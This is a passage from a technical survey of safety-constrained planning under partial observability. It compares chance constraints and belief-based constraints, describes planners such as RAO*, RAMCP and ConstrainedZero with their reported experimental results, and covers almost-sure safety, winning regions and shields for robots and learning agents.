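The inner probability is over the hidden state, and δ sets how sure the agent must be that it is safe. The outer probability is over the observations, and ε is the maximum allowed probability that the agent is ever less sure than δ. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, for example, there must be at least a 90 percent chance that the agent stays at least 95 percent sure of its safety throughout.

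The inner condition can limit quantities other than a probability. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest limiting the conditional value at risk of how far the robot intrudes into an obstacle. Unlike a bound on the probability of contact, this distinguishes a scrape from a deep collision. They also propose a condition on how much the agent learns along the way, so that it can stop exploring when it is unlikely to learn enough. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* continues this belief-based approach.

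### Does averaging over observations hide danger?

Zhitnikov and Indelman argue for their belief-based constraint by objecting to the state-based one. Suppose that a move leads to three equally likely observations, after which the probability of being safe is 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the move satisfies a chance constraint with Δ = 0.3, even though the agent is unsafe with probability 0.9 after one of the observations. The move violates the belief-based constraint with δ = 0.7 and ε = 0, because one of the three beliefs gives a probability of being safe below 0.7. It would satisfy the constraint with ε = 1/3.

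A derivation shows that observations affect the probability of a safe run only by changing which actions the agent takes. If the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, the observations cancel out of the formula, and the execution risk is the same with a perfect sensor as with no sensor.

This description is right, but what it describes isn't obviously a fault. The move in the example fails three times in ten, which is what the chance constraint was supposed to measure. The agent gets the bad observation after it has moved, when it can no longer avoid the harm. Without the sensor, the agent's belief after the move is always 0.7 safe, and the belief-based constraint accepts the move that it rejected before. The danger is the same, so a constraint on beliefs can give an agent an incentive to avoid observing.

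The belief-based constraint also puts no useful limit on the probability of a violation over a long run. Suppose a robot passes close to an obstacle at each of ten steps, with an independent 0.1 probability of touching it each time and no way of detecting contact. Every belief assigns probability 0.9 to being safe, so the plan satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0, but the probability of at least one contact is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A longer run gives the robot more opportunities to crash, so a designer who wants to limit crashes per run needs a constraint that becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. The chance constraint has this property, though Zhitnikov and Indelman consider it a drawback.

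Their objection is much stronger when the observation comes before the decision. If driving over rocks in tunnel A counts as a violation in Ho and colleagues' cave, and Δ = 0.5, then always entering A has an execution risk of 0.5 and satisfies the chance constraint. The chance constraint, like the expected-cost budget, therefore allows the rover to enter A even after a bad reading, when it could still turn away.

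### Imposing the bound at the start or at every belief

One way to handle the rover example is to keep execution risk but require er(b,π) ≤ Δ at every belief the policy can reach, not only at the start. The rover is then not allowed to enter A after a bad reading. Zhitnikov and Indelman read Santana and colleagues as doing this, and concede that it partly answers their objection. Papers differ on where the bound applies. Moss and colleagues bound the risk only from b₀, while Khonji and Khalifa write the bound for the start "or at any other history points".

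Bounding the risk only at the start makes the problem harder to solve, because the risks of all branches of the plan count toward the same limit, Δ. Khonji and colleagues show this by a reduction from the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each branch offers a gamble whose reward corresponds to an item's value and whose risk corresponds to its weight, and Δ is the weight limit. Finding the best deterministic policy is therefore NP-hard even with two steps and no hidden state, whereas an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of steps can be solved in polynomial time.

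*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) avoids the competition between histories in fully observed problems by testing each history separately. If every history passes, the whole policy is guaranteed to meet the bound at the start. Some policies that meet the bound fail the test, so the planner may miss the best policy, but on problems small enough to check, it lost only a few percent of the reward on average. The bound can also rise with the expected reward, on the grounds that mission designers will accept more risk for a better mission.

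A chance constraint imposed at every belief can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose that in one of every thousand runs a vehicle detects that its brakes have failed, and every action then has a 0.5 probability of a crash. This adds 0.0005 to the probability of a crash at the initial belief, which most designers would accept. But if the bound is Δ = 0.01 at every belief, no policy is feasible, because none can reduce the probability of a crash below 0.5 after the failure is detected.

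The bound at every belief also looks only forward, so the agent must not treat it as a fresh allowance each time it replans. By the recursion, an agent that takes an action with risk r has this much left for its average future risk:

(Δ − r) / (1 − r)

If Δ = 0.1 and the first action has a risk of 0.1, the rest of the plan has to be completely safe. But if the agent survives the action and replans with Δ = 0.1, it can take another risk of 0.1, and it can do this again each time it survives and replans.

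Zhitnikov and Indelman reset the allowance in this way in their experiments. A simulated robot steered past a round obstacle toward a goal, replanning before each of 21 moves. They ran the simulation 50 times under each constraint and set Δ = 1 − δ so that both constraints used the same number.

| Required safety δ | Steps planned ahead | Collisions, belief-based constraint (ε = 0) | Collisions, chance constraint |
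|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 12 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute the large gap in the one-step results to averaging over observations. Averaging explains part of the gap, since requiring every sampled belief to be 0.9 safe is stricter than requiring 0.9 on average. The stricter constraint also kept the robot farther from its goal. The 19 collisions in 50 runs are consistent with the chance constraint, because a risk of 0.1 at each of 21 moves permits a collision in up to 89 percent of runs.

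When the robot planned two steps ahead, the chance constraint had to cover both steps with the same allowance, and the gap nearly disappeared. When Zhitnikov and Indelman loosened the constraint in proportion to the longer horizon, collisions rose from 13 to 24 with δ = 0.7.

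## Planners for chance constraints

To decide whether an action satisfies a chance constraint, a planner needs the execution risk of everything that could follow it. During the search, part of the tree is unexplored, so the planner has to estimate the risk there. RAO* uses an estimate that is never too high, RAMCP uses one that is never too low, and ConstrainedZero uses a neural network's prediction.

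### RAO*: optimistic estimates

Santana and colleagues presented RAO* in 2016, in the same paper where they derived execution risk for hidden states. RAO* searches forward from the starting belief over a fixed number of steps and returns a deterministic policy. It uses two heuristics, or quick estimates, for beliefs it has not yet expanded. The reward heuristic never underestimates the reward the agent can still earn, and the risk heuristic never overestimates the lowest risk the agent can still achieve. The simplest risk heuristic counts only immediate failures.

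The search goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick an unexpanded belief that the current best policy can reach.
2. For each action there, compute the expected reward, the immediate risk and the possible next beliefs, and give each new belief its two estimates.
3. Remove any action whose estimated risk is more than that belief is allowed.
4. Update the estimates back up to the start, choosing at each belief the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.
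5. Stop when the best policy no longer reaches any unexpanded belief.

When the search stops, the reward and risk of the chosen policy are exact. The reward estimates for the alternatives are still optimistic, and none exceeds the chosen policy's reward, so no other feasible deterministic policy can earn more.

The allowance in step 3 follows from the recursion for execution risk. Suppose a belief may have a risk of at most Δ, and the agent takes an action with immediate risk r. If ê(o) is the optimistic risk estimate for the belief after observation o, the belief after a particular observation o′ may have a risk of at most

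[ (Δ − r)/(1 − r) − Σ Pr(o) ê(o) ] / Pr(o′)

where the sum runs over all observations except o′, and the probabilities assume that the agent was safe. An action with a higher risk than this can't belong to any feasible policy, because even the luckiest outcome in the other branches would not compensate for it.

For the rover that reads a sensor before choosing a tunnel, suppose that driving over rocks is the violation. Bad and good readings are equally likely, and entering tunnel A has a risk of 0.8 after a bad reading and 0.2 after a good one. Tunnel B has no risk. If Δ = 0.3, each branch can have a risk of up to (0.3 − 0)/0.5 = 0.6, so the planner removes "enter A" after a bad reading and keeps it after a good one.

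With Δ = 0.45, each branch is allowed a risk of 0.9, and "enter A" passes in both. But a rover that always enters A has a risk of 0.5, above the bound, because each test assumes that the rover takes tunnel B in the other branch. Zhitnikov and Indelman make the general point that the pruning test is necessary for feasibility but not sufficient. A planner must therefore still check the actions that survive it, which takes extra computation.

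Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on two problems, restoring a power supply and planning for an autonomous science agent. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Jasour and colleagues, applies the chance-constrained model to driving, where the planner controls one vehicle and the others choose their own maneuvers. Their 2018 planner, iterative RAO*, also handles continuous states and actions, whereas RAO* requires finite sets of both.

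### What a deterministic policy gives up

A chance constraint can make randomization valuable, just as a budget can. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 100 and fails with probability 0.2, while the only alternative is safe and gives no reward. If the risk bound is Δ = 0.1, a deterministic policy must refuse the gamble and gets 0. A policy that takes the gamble half the time has a risk of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 50. The gap grows without limit as the gamble's reward increases, which is why Chatterjee and colleagues warn that deterministic policies can be arbitrarily worse.

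They also measured the gap on two versions of Hallway, a maze in which a robot can sense nearby walls but doesn't know its exact position or heading. Some cells contain tasks that may earn a reward or go wrong. In the larger maze, with a risk bound of 0.41, their planner earned an average of 1,167 with randomized policies and 645 with deterministic ones. In the smaller maze, with a bound of 0.3, it averaged 696 with randomized policies and 107 with deterministic ones. Because the same planner produced both sets of policies, the comparison isolates the effect of randomizing, but it doesn't show how RAO* would have performed.

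Khonji and colleagues defend deterministic policies by arguing that users rarely trust randomized decisions in safety-critical systems. In the gamble, for instance, half the runs would have twice the permitted risk.

### Near-optimal plans in polynomial time

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a horizon of two steps, but Khonji and colleagues show that a planner can find one as close to optimal as desired in polynomial time if the horizon is fixed.

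Their formulation has a binary variable for every history that ends in an action. A plan may select at most one action after each observation, and it may select an action only if it also selects the actions leading up to it. Each history has a fixed reward and risk, computed in advance. Planning is therefore a knapsack problem on a tree, where the goal is to maximize the total reward of the selected histories while keeping their total risk at most Δ.

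For each part of the tree and each possible total reward, the algorithm records in a table the lowest risk at which a plan can reach that total. The best plan is the one with the highest total reward whose risk is within the bound. There may be exponentially many reward totals, so the algorithm first rounds the rewards to multiples of a suitable unit to limit the table's size. If rewards are nonnegative, the resulting plan earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible reward, for any chosen ε > 0. The algorithm does not round the risks, so the plan satisfies the chance constraint exactly.

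The running time is polynomial only for a fixed horizon, because the horizon appears in the exponent. With three actions and three observations, there are 2,460 histories over four steps and about 1.3 billion over ten. Khonji and colleagues argue that short horizons are realistic for applications such as self-driving cars, which plan within a horizon of about ten seconds, though the number of steps depends on how finely the planner divides that time. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) extends the model to actions of different durations.

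Khonji and colleagues also allow a plan to end before the horizon. An underwater glider, for example, can abandon its mission at any time and float to the surface. Without such an exit, the actions with the highest reward may use up the whole risk allowance early and leave no permissible way to continue. Khonji and colleagues state that RAO* can report a problem as infeasible even when a policy covering the full horizon exists.

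McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for fully observed models with chance, expected-cost or almost-sure constraints. The algorithm matches the best reward but may exceed the bound Δ by ε. McMahan proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee unless P = NP. A designer who can't accept the excess can run the algorithm with a bound of Δ − ε, though the stricter bound may reduce the reward.

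### Stopping RAO* early

Optimistic risk estimates are harmless once RAO* has finished, because the final policy no longer depends on them. If the agent has to act before then, the estimates can leave out most of the risk.

Chatterjee and colleagues construct a small, fully observed example with a risk bound of 2/3. Partway through its search, RAO* has expanded most of the states and found a policy that reaches a bad state with probability 1/4. One other reachable state is still unexpanded, and the simplest heuristic gives it a risk of 0, so the estimated total is 1/4, which is within the bound. But any deterministic policy that takes the action RAO* has chosen has a risk of 3/4, and the planner's output at that point doesn't show this.

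### RAMCP: counting only proven successes

Chatterjee and colleagues designed RAMCP (risk-aware POMCP) to avoid this problem. It treats every unexplored history as a failure until a simulation shows otherwise. In their example, the unexpanded state would have a risk of 1, and the estimated total would be at least 3/4.

RAMCP uses the payoff form of the constraint, in which a run fails if its total discounted reward is below a threshold τ. It builds two trees. The first is the usual POMCP search tree, which stores average payoffs and visit counts, and RAMCP uses it to choose actions in simulations. The second, called the explicit tree, contains only histories that reached the threshold and the histories leading up to them. RAMCP computes exact beliefs and observation probabilities for these histories instead of estimating them from samples.

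Every history h in the explicit tree has an upper bound U(h) on the lowest risk achievable from there. The bound is 0 at the end of a successful history and 1 for any history outside the tree. Whenever a simulation succeeds, RAMCP adds its history to the tree and updates the bounds back to the root:

U(h,a) = 1 − Σₒ Pr(o | h,a) · (1 − U(hao))

U(h) = minₐ U(h,a)

Here hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o. Suppose the last action of a simulation can lead to three observations with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The action's bound is 1 until a simulation succeeds by reaching the threshold. A successful simulation that ends with the first observation lowers the bound to 0.4, and a later one that ends with the second lowers it to 0.1. If no simulation ending with the third observation succeeds, the bound stays at 0.1.

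When the search time is up, RAMCP treats the explicit tree as a small, fully observed problem. It adds any missing observations as dead ends that count as failures, and estimates the reward there from the simulations' average rewards. A linear program then finds the randomized policy that maximizes expected reward while reaching a proven success with probability at least 1 − Δ. The agent draws its next action from this policy.

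After the action, the planner subtracts the reward received from the threshold and rescales the rest for discounting. It also replaces Δ with the risk that the linear program's policy assigned to the observation the agent received. The allowed risk can therefore be larger after an unlucky observation than after a lucky one. CC-POMCP's published update for expected-cost budgets does not depend on the observation in this way.

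Chatterjee and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, with unlimited search time, the probability of missing the threshold converges to a value of at most Δ, and the expected payoff converges to the best achievable. Second, even if the first search is short, the agent misses the threshold with probability at most max(u, Δ), where u is the upper bound at the root when that search ends.

A short search may leave u close to 1, which makes the second guarantee nearly useless, but the planner can detect this. If u exceeds Δ, it switches to the action with the lowest risk bound, continues minimizing risk, and can report that it has not found a feasible policy. RAO* does not report this when it is stopped early.

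### Rewards the agent cannot see

RAMCP's second tree depends on knowing for certain whether a history reached the threshold, so Chatterjee and colleagues must assume that the agent can observe its rewards.

When a cost depends on a hidden state, the same history can include both successes and failures. In the passage problem, an agent that crosses after a "clear" reading succeeds with probability 0.988 and fails with probability 0.012, with the same history in both cases. Adding that history to the explicit tree with a risk of 0 because one simulation of it succeeded would introduce the optimism that RAMCP was meant to avoid.

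Chatterjee and colleagues suggest keeping a probability distribution over the payoff accumulated so far, so that the planner can compute how likely each history is to have met the threshold. This would make the method correct but require more computation, and they did not test it. The published algorithm is therefore better suited to problems where positions are hidden than to problems where damage is hidden.

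The Hallway experiments satisfy the assumption. The two mazes had 7,680 and 67,584 states. For each risk bound, Chatterjee and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs, with 5 seconds of search before the first action and 0.1 seconds before each later one. Average payoffs tended to fall as the bound tightened, as expected if the constraint works. Some rose instead, particularly in larger problems, because the search was too short to get near the best policy. Exact belief updates were the main bottleneck. Sampled beliefs would be faster but would weaken the guarantees.

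### ConstrainedZero: learning to predict failure

RAO* and RAMCP have trouble with long horizons because they must either expand the tree or simulate runs to the end. Moss and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict what happens beyond the part of the tree they search. Their planner ConstrainedZero extends their earlier BetaZero, which adapted the game-playing program AlphaZero to POMDPs. BetaZero's network takes a belief and predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. ConstrainedZero adds a third output, the probability that the agent will fail at any time from then on.

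Training alternates between simulation and learning:

1. Run many simulated episodes, choosing each action by a tree search that uses the current network.
2. For each belief along the way, record the action probabilities from the search, the reward earned from that point on, and a 1 if the run failed at any later time or a 0 if it did not.
3. Train the network to predict these three things, and repeat.

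The network receives only summary statistics of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation. Two beliefs can match on these and still differ in risk. For example, a belief split between the two ends of a corridor can have the same mean and standard deviation as one spread along the whole of a longer corridor, but a hole in the middle is a risk only under the second.

During the search, each action at each belief has an estimated failure probability F(b,a), averaged over the simulations that tried it. If p is the immediate failure probability and p′ the estimate for the future, each simulation contributes

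p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ is a weight on future failures. With δ = 1, this is the formula for two independent events, so it can misstate the risk when a hidden fact persists, as in the hazardous passage. A weight below 1 also makes distant failures count for less than the chance constraint requires.

The independence assumption causes no error in two of the three test problems, because the agent can fail only on its last step. Before that step p = 0, and at that step p′ = 0, so there are never two risks to combine. The third problem, carbon dioxide storage, may be different because a leak can occur at more than one step.

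### The moving threshold

The obvious way to use F(b,a) is to forbid every action whose estimate exceeds Δ. But the estimates are rough, and sometimes none of the actions passes. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the target Δ₀. After each simulation, it adjusts the threshold by a small step η:

- If F(b,a) is above the threshold, add η(1 − Δ₀).
- Otherwise, subtract ηΔ₀.

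It then clips Δ(b) between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried. The search accepts an action if its estimate is at most Δ(b) or Δ₀, whichever is larger. The search therefore always accepts at least one action, and the threshold it uses is never stricter than the target.

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès for keeping prediction errors at a chosen rate when the data keep changing. With Δ₀ = 0.01, one step up is as large as 99 steps down. If the threshold settles within some range, the steps up and down must balance, so in the long run about 1 percent of the estimates are above it.

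That result applies to estimates in a search tree and does not directly measure how often the agent fails. The estimates may be wrong, and clipping can upset the balance even if they are right. If every available action has an estimated failure probability of at least 0.3, clipping raises the threshold to at least 0.3, and the agent proceeds. RAMCP would at least report that it had not met the bound. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations can lead to deviations from the target despite the convergence guarantee, and add that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee safety either.

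The adjustment also seems to go in the wrong direction, since the planner allows more risk after encountering more of it. Moss and colleagues use it to keep the search from being too cautious, and they make the steps very small. With η set to 0.00001, even a thousand consecutive estimates above the threshold would raise the threshold by only about 0.01. Larger steps led to riskier policies with higher rewards.

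### Target and achieved failure rates

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three problems:

- In this version of LightDark, the agent fails if it stops more than 1 unit from the origin.
- In aircraft collision avoidance, the agent changes its rate of climb to avoid an intruder. A near mid-air collision is a failure, and the reward penalizes alerts and reversals.
- In carbon dioxide storage, the agent drills, takes measurements and injects gas underground. Any leak is a failure.

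Each entry below gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward.

| Planner | LightDark (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | CO₂ storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% / 13.07 | 0% / −0.74 | 5% / 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% / 27.47 | 3% / −1.00 | 69% / 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1% / 1.86 | 32% / 0.00 | 100% / 6.87 |
| Network's action choice, no search | 1% / 12.88 | 0% / −0.86 | 6% / 2.45 |
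| Lowest predicted failure only | 80% / 0.05 | 0% / −1.62 | 0% / 0.00 |

The full planner met all three targets in these runs, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1 percent target. One failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of about 5 percent, and no failures with a rate of about 3 percent. The differences between the rows are much larger, so they are more informative.

The fixed threshold did surprisingly badly for a nominally stricter rule. One likely reason is that the search multiplies an action's score by zero if the action fails the test, so when every action fails, the search cannot favor the safest. The trained network was nearly as good without any search, so most of the benefit comes from training. Looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the lowest predicted failure probability failed in 80 percent of LightDark runs, so the failure prediction is not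 reliable enough to use alone.

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000, and ConstrainedZero did better than the whole range of trade-offs BetaZero produced. With ConstrainedZero, they only had to specify a failure rate instead of searching for the right penalty.

### Deleting dangerous actions

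*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, published in a journal in 2025, raises two objections to ConstrainedZero. The first is that the network learns from simulated runs, so its error in the real world is unknown. The second is that the failure estimates change during the search, so an action that looked safe may later prove dangerous, but the simulations that used it remain in the averages.

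The planner in that work enforces the belief-based constraint with ε = 0. Every belief in the tree must give the safe states a total probability of at least δ, so a single unsafe belief rules out the action that led to it. The planner can therefore check each belief as soon as it creates it, without calculating the risk of a whole subtree. If the check fails, it deletes the action and everything below it, then subtracts the deleted simulations from the averages and visit counts up to the root.

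This cleaning matters even with unlimited time. If the action space is continuous, the search keeps sampling new actions forever, and infinitely many of them will be dangerous. Their rewards can distort the value estimates and change which action looks best unless the planner removes those rewards.

The planner also checks the belief after the action but before the observation. The probability of safety in this belief is the average of the probabilities after each possible observation, including observations the search has not sampled. Suppose an observation with probability 0.1 would leave the agent only 0.5 sure of its safety, and any other would make it certain, so the average is 0.95. With δ = 0.96, the check rejects the action even if the search has never sampled the bad observation. With δ = 0.9, the action passes, and the planner will discover the problem only by sampling that observation.

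In one version, the planner discards the unsafe part of each belief before taking the next step, on the grounds that a robot that is still operating has not crashed. This can be necessary. In a mapping task with many small obstacles, the planner without this change deleted every action, including staying still, because simulated positions already inside obstacles stayed there. Keeping a second set of beliefs for this purpose at most doubled the running time.

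A variant of the algorithm converges to the best expected reward at an exponential rate. The proof treats the sampled beliefs as exact and assumes that if the sampled version of the constraint converges, it converges to the right value. It gives no convergence rate for the constraint.

The experiments compared the planner with CPFT-DPW, a planner by Jamgochian and colleagues that puts a multiplier on cost, with its budget set to zero. In a version of LightDark with a cliff and a pit, and with few simulations per step, CPFT-DPW crashed in 16 of 70 trials and the new planner in none. In another test, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. CPFT-DPW never reached the exit. Its averages included dangerous actions tried only in simulation, so it favored positions as far as possible from the forbidden area, where even a bad action could do no harm.

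Both comparisons used δ = 1, which allows no unsafe state in any belief the planner has expanded. At that setting the planner cannot accept any probability of failure in exchange for more reward, and it only needs to determine which states are possible.

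## Almost-sure safety

Almost-sure safety requires the probability of ever failing to be zero. Papers on it usually describe failures as bad states rather than as state-action pairs. The two are interchangeable, because a failing action can be modeled as a transition to a bad state. A reach-avoid specification, as Junges and colleagues call it, also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one.

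### Probability zero and impossibility

In a model with finitely many states, a failure that has probability zero cannot happen. A run that fails does so after finitely many steps, and the probability of the path up to that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use this fact in a proof about almost-sure safety.

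By contrast, a goal can be reached almost surely without being reached surely. Suppose a robot keeps trying to get through a doorway, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot could in principle fail forever, but the probability of that is zero.

Almost-sure safety is decidable, but allowing even a small risk makes the problem undecidable over an unlimited horizon. Chakraborty and colleagues search for policies that stay safe with a probability above a given threshold. They use a sampling-based planner to propose finite-state controllers, then check each one exactly. Each check takes polynomial time, but the search may never end.

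### Why only the support matters

A policy's failure probability from a belief is the average of its failure probabilities from the individual states, weighted by the belief. Since probabilities are nonnegative, this average is zero only if the failure probability is zero from every state with positive weight. A policy that is almost surely safe from one belief is therefore almost surely safe from every belief with the same support.

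The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s,a,s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(s′,a,o) > 0 }

Suppose an agent has to leave a building through one of two doors, exactly one of which has a trap behind it. The agent starts in a lobby, where it can inspect the doors or walk on into a hall. It can't go back from the hall, where all it can do is open a door. The inspection is always right. The agent can tell the lobby from the hall, so the only hidden fact is whether the trap is on the left (L) or on the right (R). The supports form a graph:

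| Support | Action | Possible next supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby {L, R} | Inspect | Lobby {L} or lobby {R} |
| Lobby {L, R} | Walk on | Hall {L, R} |
| Lobby {L} | Inspect | Lobby {L} |
| Lobby {L} | Walk on | Hall {L} |
| Hall {L, R} | Open either door | Outside or trap |
| Hall {L} | Open the left door | Trap |
| Hall {L} | Open the right door | Outside |

The rows for {R} would mirror those for {L}.

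### Computing the winning region

For pure avoidance, a solver can find the largest winning region by elimination:

1. Remove every support that contains a bad state.
2. At each remaining support, delete every action that could lead to a removed support.
3. Remove every support that has no actions left, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

In the example, step 1 removes the trap. Opening either door from hall {L, R} could lead to the trap, so the solver removes that support next. On the following pass, it deletes "walk on" from lobby {L, R}, although walking into the hall does no harm in itself. The agent can still inspect, so lobby {L, R} stays in the winning region.

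If the agent also has a goal, the solver must remove any support from which the agent cannot reach the goal using the remaining actions. Suppose the inspection is right only 99 percent of the time. No result then rules out either door, so inspecting from lobby {L, R} leaves the support unchanged. This support is winning for avoidance, because the agent can stay safe by inspecting forever, but losing for the reach-avoid specification, because the agent can never leave the building without risk.

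Any subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that is safe from every state in a set is also safe from every state in a subset. A solver therefore needs to store only the winning supports that are not contained in a larger one. The union of two winning supports is winning only if a single policy is safe from both. For example, hall {L} and hall {R} are both winning, but they require the agent to open different doors, so hall {L, R} is losing.

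This graph is not enough for some richer goals. For goals written in temporal logic, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) also checks that a policy based on supports succeeds from every underlying state.

### Searching with a SAT solver

A model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so building the whole graph is often impractical. Junges and colleagues avoid building it by using a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Their solver is extended to handle numbers too.

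The search starts from memoryless policies, which choose an action using only the latest observation. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation and which states it can reach. The main constraints are:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
- If the policy can reach a state, it can also reach every state that might follow under its actions.
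- The policy cannot reach a bad state.
- Every state that the policy can reach, other than a goal, has a numerical rank, and at least one possible next state has a lower rank.

The last constraint ensures that a path to the goal always exists. Deciding whether a memoryless winning policy exists is NP-complete, which makes it a natural task for a SAT solver. But a winning policy may need memory exponential in the number of states.

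Junges and colleagues deal with this by reusing policies already found. In one of their examples, three identical-looking corridors lead south from a passage. The middle corridor ends at the goal and the outer two end at bad states. A memoryless policy has to go the same way in all three, so it cannot both back out of the outer corridors and follow the middle one to its end. But the solver can find a memoryless policy for an agent that starts at either end of the passage. It then adds a shortcut that lets later policies switch to this one. An agent that might be in either outer corridor can now go north to the passage and switch.

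Each round adds new winning supports, and the method stops when the solver finds no more. The region is valid after every round, so a designer can stop early. The method may miss part of the largest region unless it also searches for policies with more memory.

The table compares the method with standard model checking on the full support graph, under limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. In Rocks, the agent must collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. Refuel involves a rover with a limited battery, Evade involves a faster pursuer, and Avoid involves a set of patrols. In Obstacle, the agent is unsure of its position among fixed traps.

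| Problem (grid) | States | Supports | SAT: first winning policy | SAT: full region | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks (6 × 6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | Out of time |
| Refuel (6 × 6) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 s | 6 s | 219 s |
| Evade (7 × 7) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | Out of time |
| Avoid (7 × 7) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | Out of time |
| Obstacle (8 × 8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | Out of memory |

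The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Obstacle has 65 states and as many supports as Avoid, because its agent observes almost nothing. The full-graph method finished on only 3 of the 12 instances that Junges and colleagues tried. They report that the SAT method found the largest winning region on their benchmarks, although it isn't guaranteed to do so.

Running the solver to completion takes longer than stopping at the first winning policy, but it gives the agent more freedom. In Avoid, the region contained about 7 × 10¹⁰ supports when the solver found its first winning policy and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ at the end.

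### Shields

A shield allows an action only if every support it could lead to is in the winning region. In the lobby, it blocks "walk on" until the agent has inspected the doors. The agent can safely choose any allowed action, because its true state is always in the support and no support in the winning region contains a bad state. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) makes this argument by induction over steps.

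A shielded agent might still never reach its goal. Junges and colleagues prove that it reaches the goal almost surely if its policy is fair, meaning that at any support it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

To build a shield, a designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that an avoidance shield remains valid if the model includes transitions that never happen. Leaving out a real transition can invalidate the shield. A reach-avoid shield needs the exact set of possible transitions, since the model's only path to the goal might depend on one that never happens.

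### Shielding a tree search

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to the online planner POMCP in two ways. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions at the root before the search begins. On-the-fly backtracking checks every simulated action and cuts off the branch if the resulting support is not winning. With pruning alone, simulations can still take unsafe actions deeper in the tree, which distorts the estimated values of the safe actions at the root.

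One approach to larger problems divides the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computes a winning region for each, starting with the room that contains the goal. In a neighboring room, an exit then counts as a goal if it leads into a region already known to be winning. This approach can miss safe routes that cross back and forth between rooms.

The table gives average results over ten runs, using these divided shields. No shielded run entered an unsafe state.

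| Problem (states) | No shield: reward / unsafe visits | Pruning: reward | Backtracking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 (82) | 974 / 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 (1,081) | −199 / 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8 (37,000) | 1,013 / 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9 (1.2 million) | 1,008 / 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

Backtracking did better than pruning on all four problems. On Refuel, it also far outperformed the unshielded planner, which often left the rover with an empty battery. On the largest problem, enforcing safety reduced the reward by nearly half. For the last three problems, the solver could not compute one region for the whole model within an hour.

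POMCP's sampled belief can miss a state that is possible but improbable. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a shield applied to the sample may then allow an unsafe action, and they recommend using enough samples. The planner in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* avoids this weakness by updating the exact belief support separately, so its guarantee holds however badly the sample represents the belief.

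### Shielding a learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, so without a shield it has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six problems and counted violations over 5,000 episodes, each of which could contain at most one. These are the averages for the learning algorithm REINFORCE:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
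|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal means applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. The agent then learns to avoid most of the blocked actions by itself, but its safety is no longer guaranteed. Carr and colleagues suggest this for shields that are stricter than necessary, for instance where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

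Shields can also speed up learning by keeping episodes going long enough to earn a reward. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was small in Evade, where a randomly moving agent reached the goal in only 8 percent of episodes even with a shield. The shield there mostly blocked actions with a very low probability of collision, so an unshielded agent rarely collided when it took them.

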